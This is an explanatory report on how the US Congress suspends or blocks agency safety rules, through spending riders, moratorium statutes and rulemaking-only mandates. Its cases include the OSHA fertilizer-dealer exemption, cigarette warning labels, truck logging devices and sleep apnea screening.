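# How Legislatures Suspend a Regulator's Safety Rules Until New Regulations Are Issued, and What It Means for AI

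## What does it mean to suspend a safety rule until new regulations are issued?

A legislative suspension is an act of a legislature that temporarily stops a rule from applying, or stops a regulator from enforcing it, without repealing it. The legislature may set an end date, but often the suspension lasts until the regulator issues a replacement rule or somebody finishes a study. That date or event is the suspension's end condition. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States, where Congress either changes the law or forbids an agency to spend money on the rule. Legislatures have recently begun to postpone duties in AI laws too, and the older cases are the main evidence of how such pauses turn out.

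### Where safety rules come from

A legislature rarely writes a safety rule in full. It passes a statute that sets an aim and gives an agency the power to fill in the details. Lawyers call this delegation. The requirements the agency then issues are called regulations, or "legislative rules". *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a valid regulation binds the public and the courts to the same extent as a statute.

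Because the officials who write regulations are not elected, Congress requires them to consult the public first. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish its proposed regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, state its legal authority, and let anyone comment. When the agency publishes the final version, it has to explain the rule's basis and purpose and answer the significant comments. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. This procedure, called notice and comment, generally also applies when an agency wants to change or repeal an existing regulation. An agency can skip it for "good cause", for instance where it would be impracticable, but the exception is narrow.

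Unlike a rule, guidance only explains how an agency reads the law or plans to enforce it. An agency can publish guidance without consulting anyone, but guidance has no legal force of its own. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, states in a standing notice above its interpretation letters, including *Retailer exemption from the PSM standard for anhydrous ammonia dealers* (2001), that they "cannot create additional employer obligations". The distinction is less clear in practice, because a firm that reads in a memo that inspectors will start issuing citations next summer has good reason to act on it.

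Some statutory duties, usually called self-executing duties, bind at once without any action by an agency. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires every employer to keep its workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, whether or not OSHA has written a standard for the hazard. If a legislature suspends a regulation, any self-executing duty behind it still applies. If it suspends the self-executing duty itself "until regulations are issued", a duty that never depended on the regulator stops applying until the regulator acts.

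### What counts as a suspension

When a rule is suspended, its text stays in place and, at least on paper, it takes effect again once the condition for ending the suspension is met. If the rule were repealed instead, anyone who wanted it back would have to start the process again.

A court can also halt a rule by granting a stay while it decides whether the rule is lawful, but a stay requires a lawsuit and ends with it. Agencies delay their own rules as well, often because a new president has told them to. Bowers and Sheffner report that courts have generally treated postponing a published rule as equivalent to amending it, so an agency needs notice and comment before delaying one. The Administrative Procedure Act does let an agency postpone a rule's effective date during litigation if justice requires it, but courts have refused to let agencies use that power on rules already in effect.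 Congress can stop a rule by passing a law, without notice and comment, which is one reason people who want a rule stopped quickly turn to it.

Three questions describe any suspension: what it stops, what ends it, and what protects people in the meantime.

A legislature can suspend the duty itself, so that a firm that ignores the rule breaks no law. It can suspend only enforcement, so that the duty remains but nobody polices it. It can also stop the agency from drafting a rule. In an example from farm markets rather than safety, Congress had required the US Department of Agriculture to write a rule on when a meatpacker gives some livestock sellers an "undue or unreasonable preference". When sued for missing the deadline, the department argued in an appeals court that clauses in spending laws had barred it from acting for several years (USDA, 2018). If a legislature suspended an old rule until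 the agency wrote a new one, and also forbade the agency to write it, the suspension would be permanent without a vote for repeal.

How long a suspension lasts can depend on who controls the event that ends it. A suspension with a fixed end date expires automatically, but one that lasts until new regulations are issued ends only if the agency has the staff, money and will to write them. Some end conditions depend on a body that has no stake in the rule. While the rule is suspended, the legislature can provide a substitute protection or leave people to rely on whatever other laws cover the same hazard.

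### The retail exemption from OSHA's chemical standard

In 1992 OSHA issued its Process Safety Management standard to prevent catastrophic releases of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. The standard exempted "retail facilities" but did not define them. *Process Safety Management Retail Exemption Enforcement Policy* (Galassi, 2018) quotes OSHA's explanation at the time, which was that such places, including gasoline stations, keep chemicals in small packages, so a large release is unlikely. Then, in a June 1992 letter, OSHA wrote that a business counted as retail if it earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users, according to the National Law Review. Because farmers are end users, a dealer that sold mostly to them could be exempt even if it kept a large tank of anhydrous ammonia, a common nitrogen fertilizer.

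In 2013 a fertilizer company's site in West, Texas, blew up and killed 15 people. According to the trade magazine Safety+Health, the company held more than 50,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate and believed parts of the standard did not apply to it because it sold to farmers. President Obama ordered a review of the exemption. On July 22, 2015, OSHA withdrew its earlier guidance by memo and announced that only businesses in sectors 44 and 45 of the government's industry classification, the retail trade sectors, would be exempt. The classification put farm-supply dealers under wholesale, so they would not qualify.

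The law firm Arent Fox, in *OSHA Warning*, put the number of newly covered sites at about 4,800 and the cost at more than $100 million. The dealers' trade body, the Agricultural Retailers Association (2015), counted 3,800 sites. Estimates of the cost per site differed much more. In a letter to Congress, the Agricultural Retailers Association (2016) and dozens of allied groups compared OSHA's estimate of $2,100 with an industry estimate of roughly $30,000 initially, $12,000 a year after that, and $18,000 for an audit every three years. On Arent Fox's count of sites, the initial cost would total about $10 million by OSHA's estimate and $144 million by the industry's.

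The dealers sued in September 2015 and in November asked the appropriations committees for help. They got it in December, in the documents for the fiscal 2016 spending law. The text is in the Congressional Record (2015) for December 17. Congress complained there that OSHA was using guidance to change longstanding policy, and listed three memos from that June and July. It acted on only one of them. During fiscal year 2016 OSHA was not to enforce the July 22 policy on retail facilities, and the Labor Department was not to treat that policy as being in force, until two things had happened:

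- the Census Bureau had established a new industry code for "Farm Supply Retailers" within the retail sectors, 44 and 45;
- the Secretary of Labor, acting through OSHA, had "carried out all notice and comment rulemaking procedures" and invited meaningful public participation.

#### What it stopped

The direction stopped enforcement of the memo and ended its status as policy. The 1992 standard still applied to the chemical plants and other sites it already covered.

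It was also weaker than most accounts suggest. The wording was in the explanatory statement, a document that goes with the spending law and tells agencies how Congress wants them to carry it out, but the trade press reported it as a "rider", meaning a binding clause in the law itself. The Agricultural Retailers Association knew the difference, and in March 2016 asked Congress to put the bar into the statutory text next time. Agri-Pulse (2016), a farm-policy news service, noted in June that such language "does not have the force of law". Other limits on OSHA are in the spending laws themselves. One keeps it from making routine safety inspections at businesses with ten or fewer employees in low-hazard industries, and OSHA still lists the exempt industries for 2026.

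OSHA followed Congress's direction only in part. It had already given dealers until July 22, 2016, to comply. On December 23, 2015, it postponed enforcement to September 30, the last day of the fiscal year, as The Synergist (2016) reported. Congress had therefore delayed enforcement by ten weeks from OSHA's own timetable. In January, the dealers' groups told their members, in a statement that Agri-Pulse carried, that OSHA did not intend to hold a formal rulemaking and believed the direction would expire when the fiscal year ended.

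#### What would have ended it

So there were three ways out: both conditions met, a new law, or the end of the fiscal year.

OSHA had the power to meet the rulemaking condition but not the Census condition. The Census condition was also odd because meeting it would have lifted the suspension but left the July memo with few dealers to apply to. The memo exempted businesses in sectors 44 and 45 as defined by "the current and any future updates", in the wording that the law firm Williams Mullen quotes in *Previously-Exempt Retailers Now Subject to PSM Standard*. If the Census Bureau had created a retail code for farm-supply dealers, the dealers who moved into it would have become exempt under the memo's test.

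In its March letter, the association also asked for a third condition, an independent cost-benefit analysis, and for a bar that would extend into "future years". By June, a Senate committee report for the next fiscal year included the demand for the analysis.

#### What protected people meanwhile

Congress supplied no substitute rule, so workers and neighbours had only the rules that already applied. OSHA had separate standards for storing ammonium nitrate and anhydrous ammonia. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its Risk Management Program for sites with dangerous chemicals. OSHA acknowledged in October 2015 that this programme already covered the dealers, according to the policy text reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA extends the compliance deadline for the REVISED PSM “Retail” Exemption* (2015). EPA's programme partly depends on OSHA's standard, though. EPA modelled the programme's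 strictest tier on that standard, and had to issue its own policy on what OSHA's July memo meant for the programme (Matthiessen, 2015, *EPA Policy on OSHA Reinterpretation of PSM Retail Exemption*). The industry also had a voluntary certification scheme, ResponsibleAg, with more than 1,800 fertilizer facilities taking part, according to CropLife's *Congress Halts OSHA Overreach; Significant Victory For Ag Retailers*.

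Under OSHA's own grace period of October 2015, inspectors could still step in when workers were in immediate and severe danger and the employer had made no reasonable effort to deal with it. OSHA had much less discretion after the December revision, according to Williams Mullen.

### The ruling, and the ten years since

The suspension was cut short on September 23, 2016, a week before the fiscal year ended, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the dealers. Bloomberg Law's *Fertilizer Exemption Guidance Vacated in Win for Agriculture* (2016) reported a unanimous opinion by Judge Sri Srinivasan. According to Justia's summary, *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016), the court distinguished two kinds of OSHA action. OSHA may use a memo to adjust how it detects violations or enforces a standard. But an action that corrects a particular hazard is a "standard",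 whatever OSHA calls it, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires notice and comment. The court found that narrowing the exemption was the second kind and vacated the memo, which left Congress's direction with nothing to suspend. In December, the court refused to rehear the case.

By then OSHA had changed course on rulemaking. In May 2016 the U.S. Department of Labor's *28(j) Letter* (2016) informed the court that OSHA had that day begun consulting small businesses, the first step towards a broad update of the 1992 standard, and was considering whether to include the retail change. OSHA finished that consultation in August 2016. Its next public step was a stakeholder meeting in October 2022, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA’s progress in revising the PSM Standard*. In September 2025 OSHA moved the project to its list of long-term actions, as J. J. Keller reported in *OSHA releases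 long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The law firm Orr & Reno reports that the project is still on that list in the 2026 agenda, which means that OSHA expects to take no new step within twelve months. OSHA first asked the public for information on modernising the standard in December 2013 and has yet to publish a proposed rule.

In April 2018 Thomas Galassi, then OSHA's head of enforcement, told the agency's regional offices not to cite three groups of farm-trade wholesalers under the standard. One group was farm-supply dealers, which he listed under a wholesale code, as before. In a proposal with a comment deadline of April 10, 2026, EPA included its own definition of a retail facility among the points it may amend, this time by notice and comment.

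### A defence of procedure, or a loss of protection

Congress has a strong case on procedure. OSHA had applied one test for 23 years, thousands of businesses had planned around it, and the agency replaced it without giving them a chance to object. A court with no stake in the politics then also concluded that the change required rulemaking. Taking comments would have required OSHA to explain in public why its cost estimate was a fourteenth of the industry's.

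People who see the suspension as a loss of protection start from the 1992 standard. As EHS Daily Advisor argued, OSHA itself created the over-broad exemption through interpretation letters. The standard's text exempted retail facilities, and OSHA's reason was that they sold small packages. The half-of-income test, which extended the exemption to dealers with bulk tanks, came later in a letter. OSHA could loosen the standard by letter, but tightening it again required a full rulemaking, and OSHA has not yet proposed a rule. On this reading, "until there is a rulemaking" has meant ten years so far. The Census condition also fits this reading much better than the view that Congress was defending procedure, since that would have required only public comment.

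The court is more responsible for the outcome than Congress is. Congress's direction delayed enforcement by ten weeks at most, and OSHA was ready to start enforcing on the day it lapsed. It is harder to judge how much safety the workers lost. Galassi himself wrote that OSHA's ammonia storage standard "addresses similar types of ammonia hazards" to the broader one, which gives some support to the industry's complaint about duplication. The chemical that exploded at West was ammonium nitrate, while the dealers' dispute with OSHA was mainly over anhydrous ammonia. It is therefore far from clear that the 2015 memo would have prevented the explosion that prompted it, even if it had been in force two years earlier.

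## How does a ban on spending stop a rule from being enforced?

Congress's 2015 direction to OSHA about retail facilities did not bind the agency because it was not in the text of the spending law. To bind an agency, Congress usually uses a limitation rider, a clause in the law itself that forbids the agency to use its funds for a stated purpose. The rider leaves the rule unchanged, but it can stop enforcement because an agency can do almost nothing about a rule without spending money. Inspectors and lawyers draw salaries, and even a warning letter takes paid staff time.

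Under the Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. *House Practice*, the U.S. House of Representatives' guide to its procedure, describes that clause as a strict limitation on the executive branch. Congress can therefore give an agency a task in one law and decline to pay for it in another. The House and Senate both accept riders on that reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016).

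### What the words forbid

Most riders open with the same wording. One in the spending law for fiscal 2008 begins "None of the funds made available under this Act may be used" and then forbids EPA to "promulgate or implement" a proposed change to its rules on hazardous air pollutants. To promulgate a rule is to issue it officially. The rest of the clause only identifies the proposal by its date and page in the Federal Register.

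*Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* (Copeland, 2008), another Congressional Research Service report, collects dozens of such clauses. These examples from the report show that a rider stops only the stages of an agency's work that its verbs cover.

| Verbs in the rider | Target | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|---|
| plan, finalize, implement | Any new grading standard for tyres | Apply the three existing grades |
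| prepare, propose, promulgate | New fuel economy standards for cars, fiscal 1996 to 2001 | Apply the old standards |
| issue a final regulation | A rule on transit grants, fiscal 2008 | Review comments on its proposal |
| administer, enforce | OSHA standards at employers with ten or fewer workers in low-injury industries | Write new standards, and advise and train these employers |
| prescribe, issue, administer, enforce | OSHA standards at farms with ten or fewer workers and no temporary labour camp | Almost nothing about those farms |
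| delay | EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water, fiscal 2002 | Carry out the rule |

If Congress wants a better rule, it can forbid enforcement of the old one and leave the agency free to draft a replacement. A ban on planning or proposing rules keeps the existing ones in place, because the agency cannot begin work on new ones. Some riders ban one step of rulemaking but allow others. For fiscal 1998, Congress forbade OSHA to issue even a proposed standard on ergonomics (injuries from repetitive or awkward work) before September 30, 1998, but expressly let it continue developing one and publish voluntary guidelines.

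A rider can also protect a safety rule from the agency that is supposed to apply it, as the last row of the table shows. In January 2001 EPA published a rule that cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration postponed its effective date, first to May 2001 and then to February 2002. Congress responded with a rider that barred EPA from spending money to delay the rule any further.

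A ban's reach also depends on which money it names. A ban on funds "in this Act" covers only the agencies that the act pays for, while a ban on funds in "this or any other Act" covers money from other acts too. Congress can also put a rider among the general provisions that apply across the government. Some riders add a phrase such as "or any similar proposals" so that an agency can't drop a forbidden proposal and publish a near copy. A rider on EPA's pesticide fees included that phrase from fiscal 2000 to 2003.

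A spending ban helps firms when an agency enforces a rule after the fact, but it can keep them out of business when they need the agency's approval before they can sell anything. In the fiscal 2008 law, Congress forbade the Department of Agriculture to pay anyone to inspect horses before slaughter. Federal law does not let a plant sell meat commercially without inspection, so no plant could legally sell horse meat for people to eat while the ban lasted. Plants had tried to get around an earlier, similar ban by paying for the inspections themselves under a fee scheme, and the 2008 ban also covered the regulation behind that scheme.

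### From committee to signature

A spending bill starts in the House Appropriations Committee, whose members specialise in budgets. Safety+Health's *Good question* reports that at a July 2012 drafting session on the labour bill, which contained several limits on OSHA, Representative Rosa DeLauro asked, "What are these all doing in the bill?" She objected that the committee had no expertise in the subjects the riders covered. Copeland reports that the legal scholar Neal Devins made the same complaint in 1987, arguing that riders keep the committees that know a subject from working on it.

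Both chambers have rules against making policy in spending bills. House Rule XXI keeps out clauses that change existing law, which the House calls "legislation", and Senate Rule XVI restricts amendments of that kind. A limitation is allowed because it only withholds money. The difference can depend on phrasing. When the House debated a fortifications bill for fiscal 1910, a member moved that all material bought under it "shall be of American manufacture", and the chair ruled the amendment out of order. Members then reworded it to bar spending on anything except American goods, and the chair allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* explains that congressional researchers avoid the word "rider" partly because people use it both for limitations and for clauses that change the law outright.

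Under the test the House has refined over the years, a proper limitation may not waive existing law, change how much discretion an official has, impose new duties, or make funding depend on a contingency. The Senate also bars contingent limitations. These tests count against the suspensions this report covers, because "until the agency issues new regulations" is a contingency, and requiring the agency to first write a rule or finish a study usually gives it a new duty.

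Congress still passes such clauses. Copeland lists 15 conditional restrictions in the spending laws for fiscal 1999 to 2008. One, from fiscal 2006, forbade EPA to rely on pesticide studies in which researchers deliberately dosed people until EPA had issued a final rule on such studies. The clause gave EPA 180 days, required at least 90 days of public comment and prescribed part of the rule's content, including a ban on using pregnant women or children as subjects. EPA finished the rule early in 2006, within about six months. Another clause blocked a 1987 rule on eligibility for the Indian Health Service until the service had requested a budget that covered the extra cost and Congress itself had enacted it. That clause had no deadline. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, found versions of it in the spending laws from 1988 to 2009.

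The chamber rules fail to stop these clauses because a member has to enforce them by raising a point of order on the floor, and the majority can prevent that. In the House, most spending bills have for decades come to the floor under a special rule that waives nearly all such objections in advance. In the Senate, a member whose amendment changes the law can argue that it is germane to policy language already in the House bill. If the chair finds such language, the Senate decides by simple majority whether the amendment is germane. The House also forbids its negotiators to agree to Senate policy language in the final text, but a special rule can waive that too, and the Senate has no such ban. Once enacted, a clause has the full force of law even if it broke every one of these rules.

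A House member who wants to add a new spending limitation, or rider, from the floor has to wait until the clerk has read the whole bill. The majority leader can then move to end the amending stage before anyone offers it. Unless a special rule provides otherwise, the majority's leaders can therefore block floor riders they dislike.

The president must then sign or veto the whole bill, and cannot reject a single clause. A veto can leave several departments without money, so most presidents sign and state their objections. In signing statements, President Reagan objected that such clauses interpret existing law indirectly, and President George W. Bush reserved what he regarded as his constitutional powers. As of 2008, Copeland knew of no president who had told agencies to ignore a rider on rulemaking. The courts would have to decide whether a president could lawfully do so.

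A veto threat does have some force while Congress is still negotiating the text. In 2001 the Transportation Department planned to admit Mexican trucks to the whole United States, as a trade ruling required. In June the House voted to bar the department from spending money to process the truckers' applications, and President Bush threatened a veto. Congress dropped the ban in exchange for $140 million for border inspection stations and safety conditions written into the law. MacDonald uses the case to argue that a rider like this one can change policy without becoming law. He treats it as a dispute within a unified government, but Democrats had taken control of the Senate three weeks before the House vote, which gave the White House another reason to bargain.

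### Why officials obey

An official who ignores a rider takes a personal risk. The Antideficiency Act, whose earliest version dates from 1870, forbids federal employees to spend or commit more money than Congress has made available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reasons that if a rider makes no money available for enforcing a rule, any spending on enforcing it violates the Act.

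The Act's penalties fall on individuals. An agency can suspend an offender without pay or dismiss him, and an official who breaks the Act knowingly and wilfully faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The head of the agency must also report each violation to the president and Congress. Criminal prosecutions are practically unknown, and the reporting duty probably does more to deter violations, because agency heads don't want to report them to the committee that sets their budget.

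In 2011 GAO concluded that the White House science office had broken the Act by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, which a rider had forbidden. The Justice Department had advised the office that the rider was unconstitutional as applied to those meetings, and the office's director kept his job. So the Act does not settle a dispute between Congress and a president who claims a constitutional power. It is a stronger deterrent for an ordinary inspector or regional manager, who has no such legal opinion to rely on and no reason to test the limits of a rider's wording.

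### What a rider leaves in force

A limitation rider cannot remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of rules in force. Copeland stresses that a final rule already in effect "will continue to be binding law" even when a rider forbids the agency to enforce it. A factory still has to install the pollution equipment and file the paperwork, although the agency is unlikely to check.

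The usual wording of a rider also does not excuse violations committed while it is in force. Once the rider lapses, the agency could in principle pursue those violations if the time limit for penalties has not run out. That limit is five years for most federal civil penalties, but OSHA has only six months to issue a citation, so a rider that lasts a full year permanently protects most past workplace violations.

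Other people may also be able to apply the rule. Some agencies are funded partly by fees from the firms they regulate, and Copeland notes that a ban on appropriated funds may not cover that money. The legal scholar Kate Stith disagrees, arguing that all spending in the name of the United States needs an appropriation. Congress can avoid this dispute by writing the ban more broadly. In fiscal 1999 it restricted a rule on milk marketing by barring the use of funds from the appropriations act, any other act "or any other source".

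State governments enforce many EPA and OSHA rules, often with their own money and legal powers, and a rider on federal funds does not stop them. Copeland adds that federal grants largely lose their federal character once a state receives them, so a state programme may be able to continue even when the federal government pays part of its costs. States can also set stricter standards than the federal ones, or standards for hazards that no federal rule covers.

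Private lawsuits can also enforce a rule, but only where Congress has authorized them. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act let citizens sue polluters directly, and a ban on EPA's spending does not stop those suits. The Occupational Safety and Health Act gives workers no comparable right to sue an employer for breaking an OSHA standard. A spending ban therefore has the most effect where a federal agency is the only enforcer, as OSHA is for private employers in about half the states.

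An agency that may not issue a rule on a subject can publish guidance on it instead, and the executive branch can move the work to an office that the rider does not cover. In 1986 a House committee voted to cut off money for the White House budget office's reviews of new regulations. The budget director, James Miller, answered that if Congress took the money away "we will do it in the White House", and if not there, at the Justice Department or at Commerce. In a settlement with Congress, the office kept its money in return for being more open about the reviews.

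### Expiry and renewal

The courts and GAO presume that a clause in an annual spending law lasts only as long as the money does, normally until September 30. Congress can make the clause last longer by using words such as "and each year thereafter" or by naming several years. Otherwise, Congress must enact the clause again to keep it in force.

Congress often renews a rider without voting on it. When it has not finished a spending bill by the start of the fiscal year, it passes a continuing resolution, a law that extends the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months, or sometimes for the whole year. The one for fiscal 2007 lasted the full year and extended nine of the previous year's spending acts. It repeated few of their riders on rulemaking, but one sentence extended all the "requirements, authorities, conditions, limitations, and other provisions" of the old acts, and Copeland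 counts the riders as in force for 2007 on that basis. A legislature that cannot agree on a budget thus renews its old riders automatically, and anyone who wants one removed has to win an exception.

The clearest example of renewal in a safety rule concerns truck drivers' hours. Drivers may work only limited hours before they must rest, and in 2012 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to make most of them record those hours on an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and is harder to falsify than a paper log. The department issued its rule in 2015, and the requirement took effect in December 2017. Livestock haulers objected that a driver who runs out of hours has to stop, leaving the animals in a parked truck in the heat or the cold. After two short waivers from the department, Congress used the spending law of March 2018 to forbid it to spend money on enforcing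 the requirement against haulers of livestock or insects (mostly bees on their way to pollinate crops).

Congress has repeated the ban in later spending laws. The 2012 statute still requires the devices, the regulation is still on the books, and the limits on driving hours still apply to livestock haulers, who may record their hours on paper. The department calls this an exemption and tells these drivers that it applies until further notice. The rider doesn't require anyone to study the risk or write a better rule for animal transport, so its only end condition is the end of the fiscal year. Each renewal also makes the next more likely, because if Congress let the ban lapse, haulers who had never bought a device would immediately be in violation.

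The small-farm rider on OSHA has lasted longer. Copeland traced it back to at least 1991 and found it in every year from fiscal 1999 to 2008. The ban on new tyre grades dates from 1996. A Senate committee said in 1998 that the case for labelling tyres by fuel economy was too weak and the cost too high. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended giving buyers that information. Congress kept the rider, and although it ordered a consumer information programme on tyre efficiency in 2007, it still ruled out permanent labels on the tyres. Riders can also continue after an agency has dropped the proposal they block. The Agriculture Department withdrew a proposal on sharing the cost of animal disease programmes in August 2005, and Congress was still forbidding it to finalise that proposal three years later.

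### How often Congress does it

Copeland found nearly two dozen riders on rules or enforcement in the fiscal 2008 law. He sorted them into four groups, and a table at the end of his report extends the count to the nine years before, for a total of 64 distinct provisions:

- 12 that stop an agency from finalising a particular proposal
- 22 that keep it from making rules on a subject
- 15 that bar it from implementing or enforcing something
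- 15 that depend on a condition.

Seven of the 64 riders appear in all ten years, including the OSHA bans for small farms and small employers. Another 29 appear in only one year, though nine of those first appeared in 2008 and may have continued. Over roughly the same period, Congress cancelled only one rule through the Congressional Review Act, its fast-track procedure for disapproving rules. Copeland found the riders by searching the laws for phrases such as "none of the funds" and "final rule", so he probably missed some. He also left out directions that appear only in committee statements, so he would have missed the OSHA retail direction.

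In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, MacDonald (2010) found that Congress used more riders when it had reason to distrust how the president would direct the agencies, usually when the other party held the White House. He used two datasets, one of all policy riders in the bills that the House Appropriations Committee reported from 1993 to 2002, and one of all enacted riders that forbade regulatory action from 1989 to 2009.

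In his 2013 study, MacDonald tracked the 105 distinct riders in the second set from year to year. They lasted 4.88 years on average, but the median was only two years because a minority lasted very long. Some riders were still in force in 2009, so the true average is probably longer. When one party took both Congress and the White House after a period of divided government, the estimated chance that Congress would drop a rider in a given year rose by between 40% and 72%, depending on the model. There was weaker evidence that a divided government keeps its riders going while it remains in place. This pattern appeared only after MacDonald controlled for other features of the riders, and even then it missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

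These results suggest that how long a rider lasts depends more on elections than on whether anyone has fixed the rule. But a rule does not always come back when its rider ends. From fiscal 1999 to 2001, Congress barred agencies from writing rules to carry out the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The riders stopped in fiscal 2002, after President Bush had announced that he opposed the treaty and there were no rules left to block.

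The latest figure on proposed riders is partisan. *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*, a House Democratic fact sheet from Rep. Bobby Scott's office, claims that Republicans tried to attach more than 140 policy provisions to a fiscal 2026 package covering commerce, justice, science, energy, water, the interior and the environment, and that Democrats removed them all. Democrats made the count and chose which provisions to call extreme. The list includes limitation riders but also other provisions, such as orders to hold oil and gas lease sales. It covers only proposals that failed, so it doesn't show how many older riders stayed in the package.

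Even so, the list shows that the conditional form is still popular. One of the failed provisions would have blocked certain permits for offshore wind farms until GAO had finished a study, and another would have blocked limits on snapper and grouper fishing until a third party had reviewed the science. A third would have withheld at least 60% of the federal firearms bureau's budget unless it processed certain gun applications within 120 days if filed on paper and 60 days if filed online. The Democrats pointed out that losing most of its money would make it harder for the bureau to meet those deadlines.

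## What other laws and procedures pause a rule?

A limitation rider restricts an agency's spending, so it usually ends with the fiscal year and leaves the rule itself binding. A legislature that wants to suspend the duty to comply, or keep an agency out of a subject for years, has to use another method. Bowers and Sheffner write that Congress can instead pass an ordinary statute, use the fast track of the Congressional Review Act, or dictate the procedure an agency must follow. Congress can also let the law that authorizes a rule expire. In Australia a single chamber of parliament can cancel a regulation, and in some US states a committee of legislators has had the power to suspend one.

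### A moratorium written into statute

A moratorium statute forbids a kind of rule, or its enforcement, for a stated period. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, and the president must agree unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A moratorium can do more than a rider because it can last for years, binds the agency regardless of which funds the agency uses, and can also bind the states.

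Congress paused a rule on cigarette warnings in 1965. In January 1964, a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, had reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced that it planned to require a health warning on cigarette packs and in cigarette advertisements. Klebe (1979) describes what happened next in *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*. The FTC issued its rule on June 23, to apply from July 1965. A House committee opened hearings the same day, and its chairman, Oren Harris, then asked the FTC to delay the effective date so the committee could study the subject. The FTC agreed, although it was not legally required to, which gave Congress a year to write a law.

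The Senate voted 72 to 5 for a bill that would bar mandatory warnings in cigarette advertisements for three years, while the House wanted to bar them permanently. The compromise, the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), barred them until July 1, 1969. It also required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. Congress therefore took over the half of the FTC's rule that dealt with packs and suspended the half that dealt with advertising. President Johnson signed the bill, although some members of Congress had urged him to veto it because, in their words, it "protects only the cigarette industry".

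Congress also left open whether the FTC had the power to issue such a rule at all, which was part of the tobacco companies' dispute with the agency. Once the bar expired, the FTC would have whatever authority it had held before, and that authority would still be in doubt. In the meantime, the health department and the FTC had to send Congress yearly reports with recommendations, so Congress would have fresh evidence by then. The first health report, in 1967, reviewed more than 2,000 new studies and found that they strengthened the conclusions of 1964.

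During those years, another agency required warnings about smoking beyond the pack label. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that television and radio stations ran cigarette advertisements without giving the other side. The FCC agreed and ordered stations that ran them to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. An appeals court upheld the order in 1968. Congress had barred anyone from requiring a statement inside an advertisement, but the FCC was requiring separate broadcasts.

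In May 1969, the FTC again proposed requiring a warning in cigarette advertisements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). The statutory bar on such a requirement expired on July 1, but the agency still had not finished its rule nine months later, when President Nixon signed the *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970) on April 1, 1970. The act forbade the FTC to act on the pending rule before July 1971. After that date, the agency would have to send Congress the text of the rule and its reasons, then wait six months "in order that the Congress may act if it so desires".

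The FTC secured warnings in cigarette advertising through a settlement rather than a rule. According to an FTC working paper, the six major manufacturers agreed to them in a 1972 consent order, eight years after the agency first tried to require them.

Those eight years brought gains as well as losses. In the 1970 Act, Congress also strengthened the label on packs and banned cigarette advertising from television and radio after January 1, 1971, which went well beyond anything in the suspended rule. But the broadcast ban also ended stations' obligation to give airtime to the case against smoking, which applied only while they carried cigarette advertisements. The suspension's fixed end date was partly responsible for the result. When it came, the FTC could propose a rule again, and the industry had to ask Congress for an extension instead of relying on Congress to do nothing.

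Congress's limits on the states have lasted much longer than its moratorium on the FTC. In 1992 the Supreme Court read the 1965 Act as stopping federal and state bodies from mandating particular warnings, but not as stopping smokers from suing for damages. In the 1970 Act, Congress replaced that bar with a broader one that has no end date, under which no state may impose any requirement "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. Three decades after the FTC moratorium ended, the Court relied on this clause in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* to strike down Massachusetts rules against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground.

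### An order to act only by rulemaking

Congress can let an agency regulate a subject but bar it from taking the quicker route of issuing guidance. By 2013 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, was considering how to have truck drivers screened for obstructive sleep apnoea. In this disorder the airway closes repeatedly during sleep, and the resulting tiredness makes a driver considerably more likely to crash. The industry wanted an assurance that the agency would not introduce screening through guidance alone.

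Under a three-sentence law, *Public Law 113-45* (2013), the Secretary of Transportation may implement or enforce a requirement to screen, test or treat commercial drivers for sleep disorders "only if the requirement is adopted pursuant to a rulemaking proceeding". The House passed the bill by 405 to 0 and the Senate by unanimous consent, and President Obama signed it about three weeks after the House took it up. FleetOwner's *Trucking rests easy as sleep apnea bill signed into law* (2013) noted that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had already said publicly that it thought rulemaking was the right course. The bill was easy to pass because lawmakers gave up little by voting for good procedure, and the agency had no reason to fight it.

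The law stops only new requirements that an agency creates without a rulemaking. It exempts any requirement in force before September 1, 2013. Drivers therefore still had to pass a physical examination to get a medical certificate, which lasts up to 24 months, according to a committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives. Drivers with a breathing disorder likely to interfere with safe driving could already be refused a certificate. The law has no end date. The agency satisfies it by completing a rule, but the law neither requires the agency to start one nor sets a deadline for finishing.

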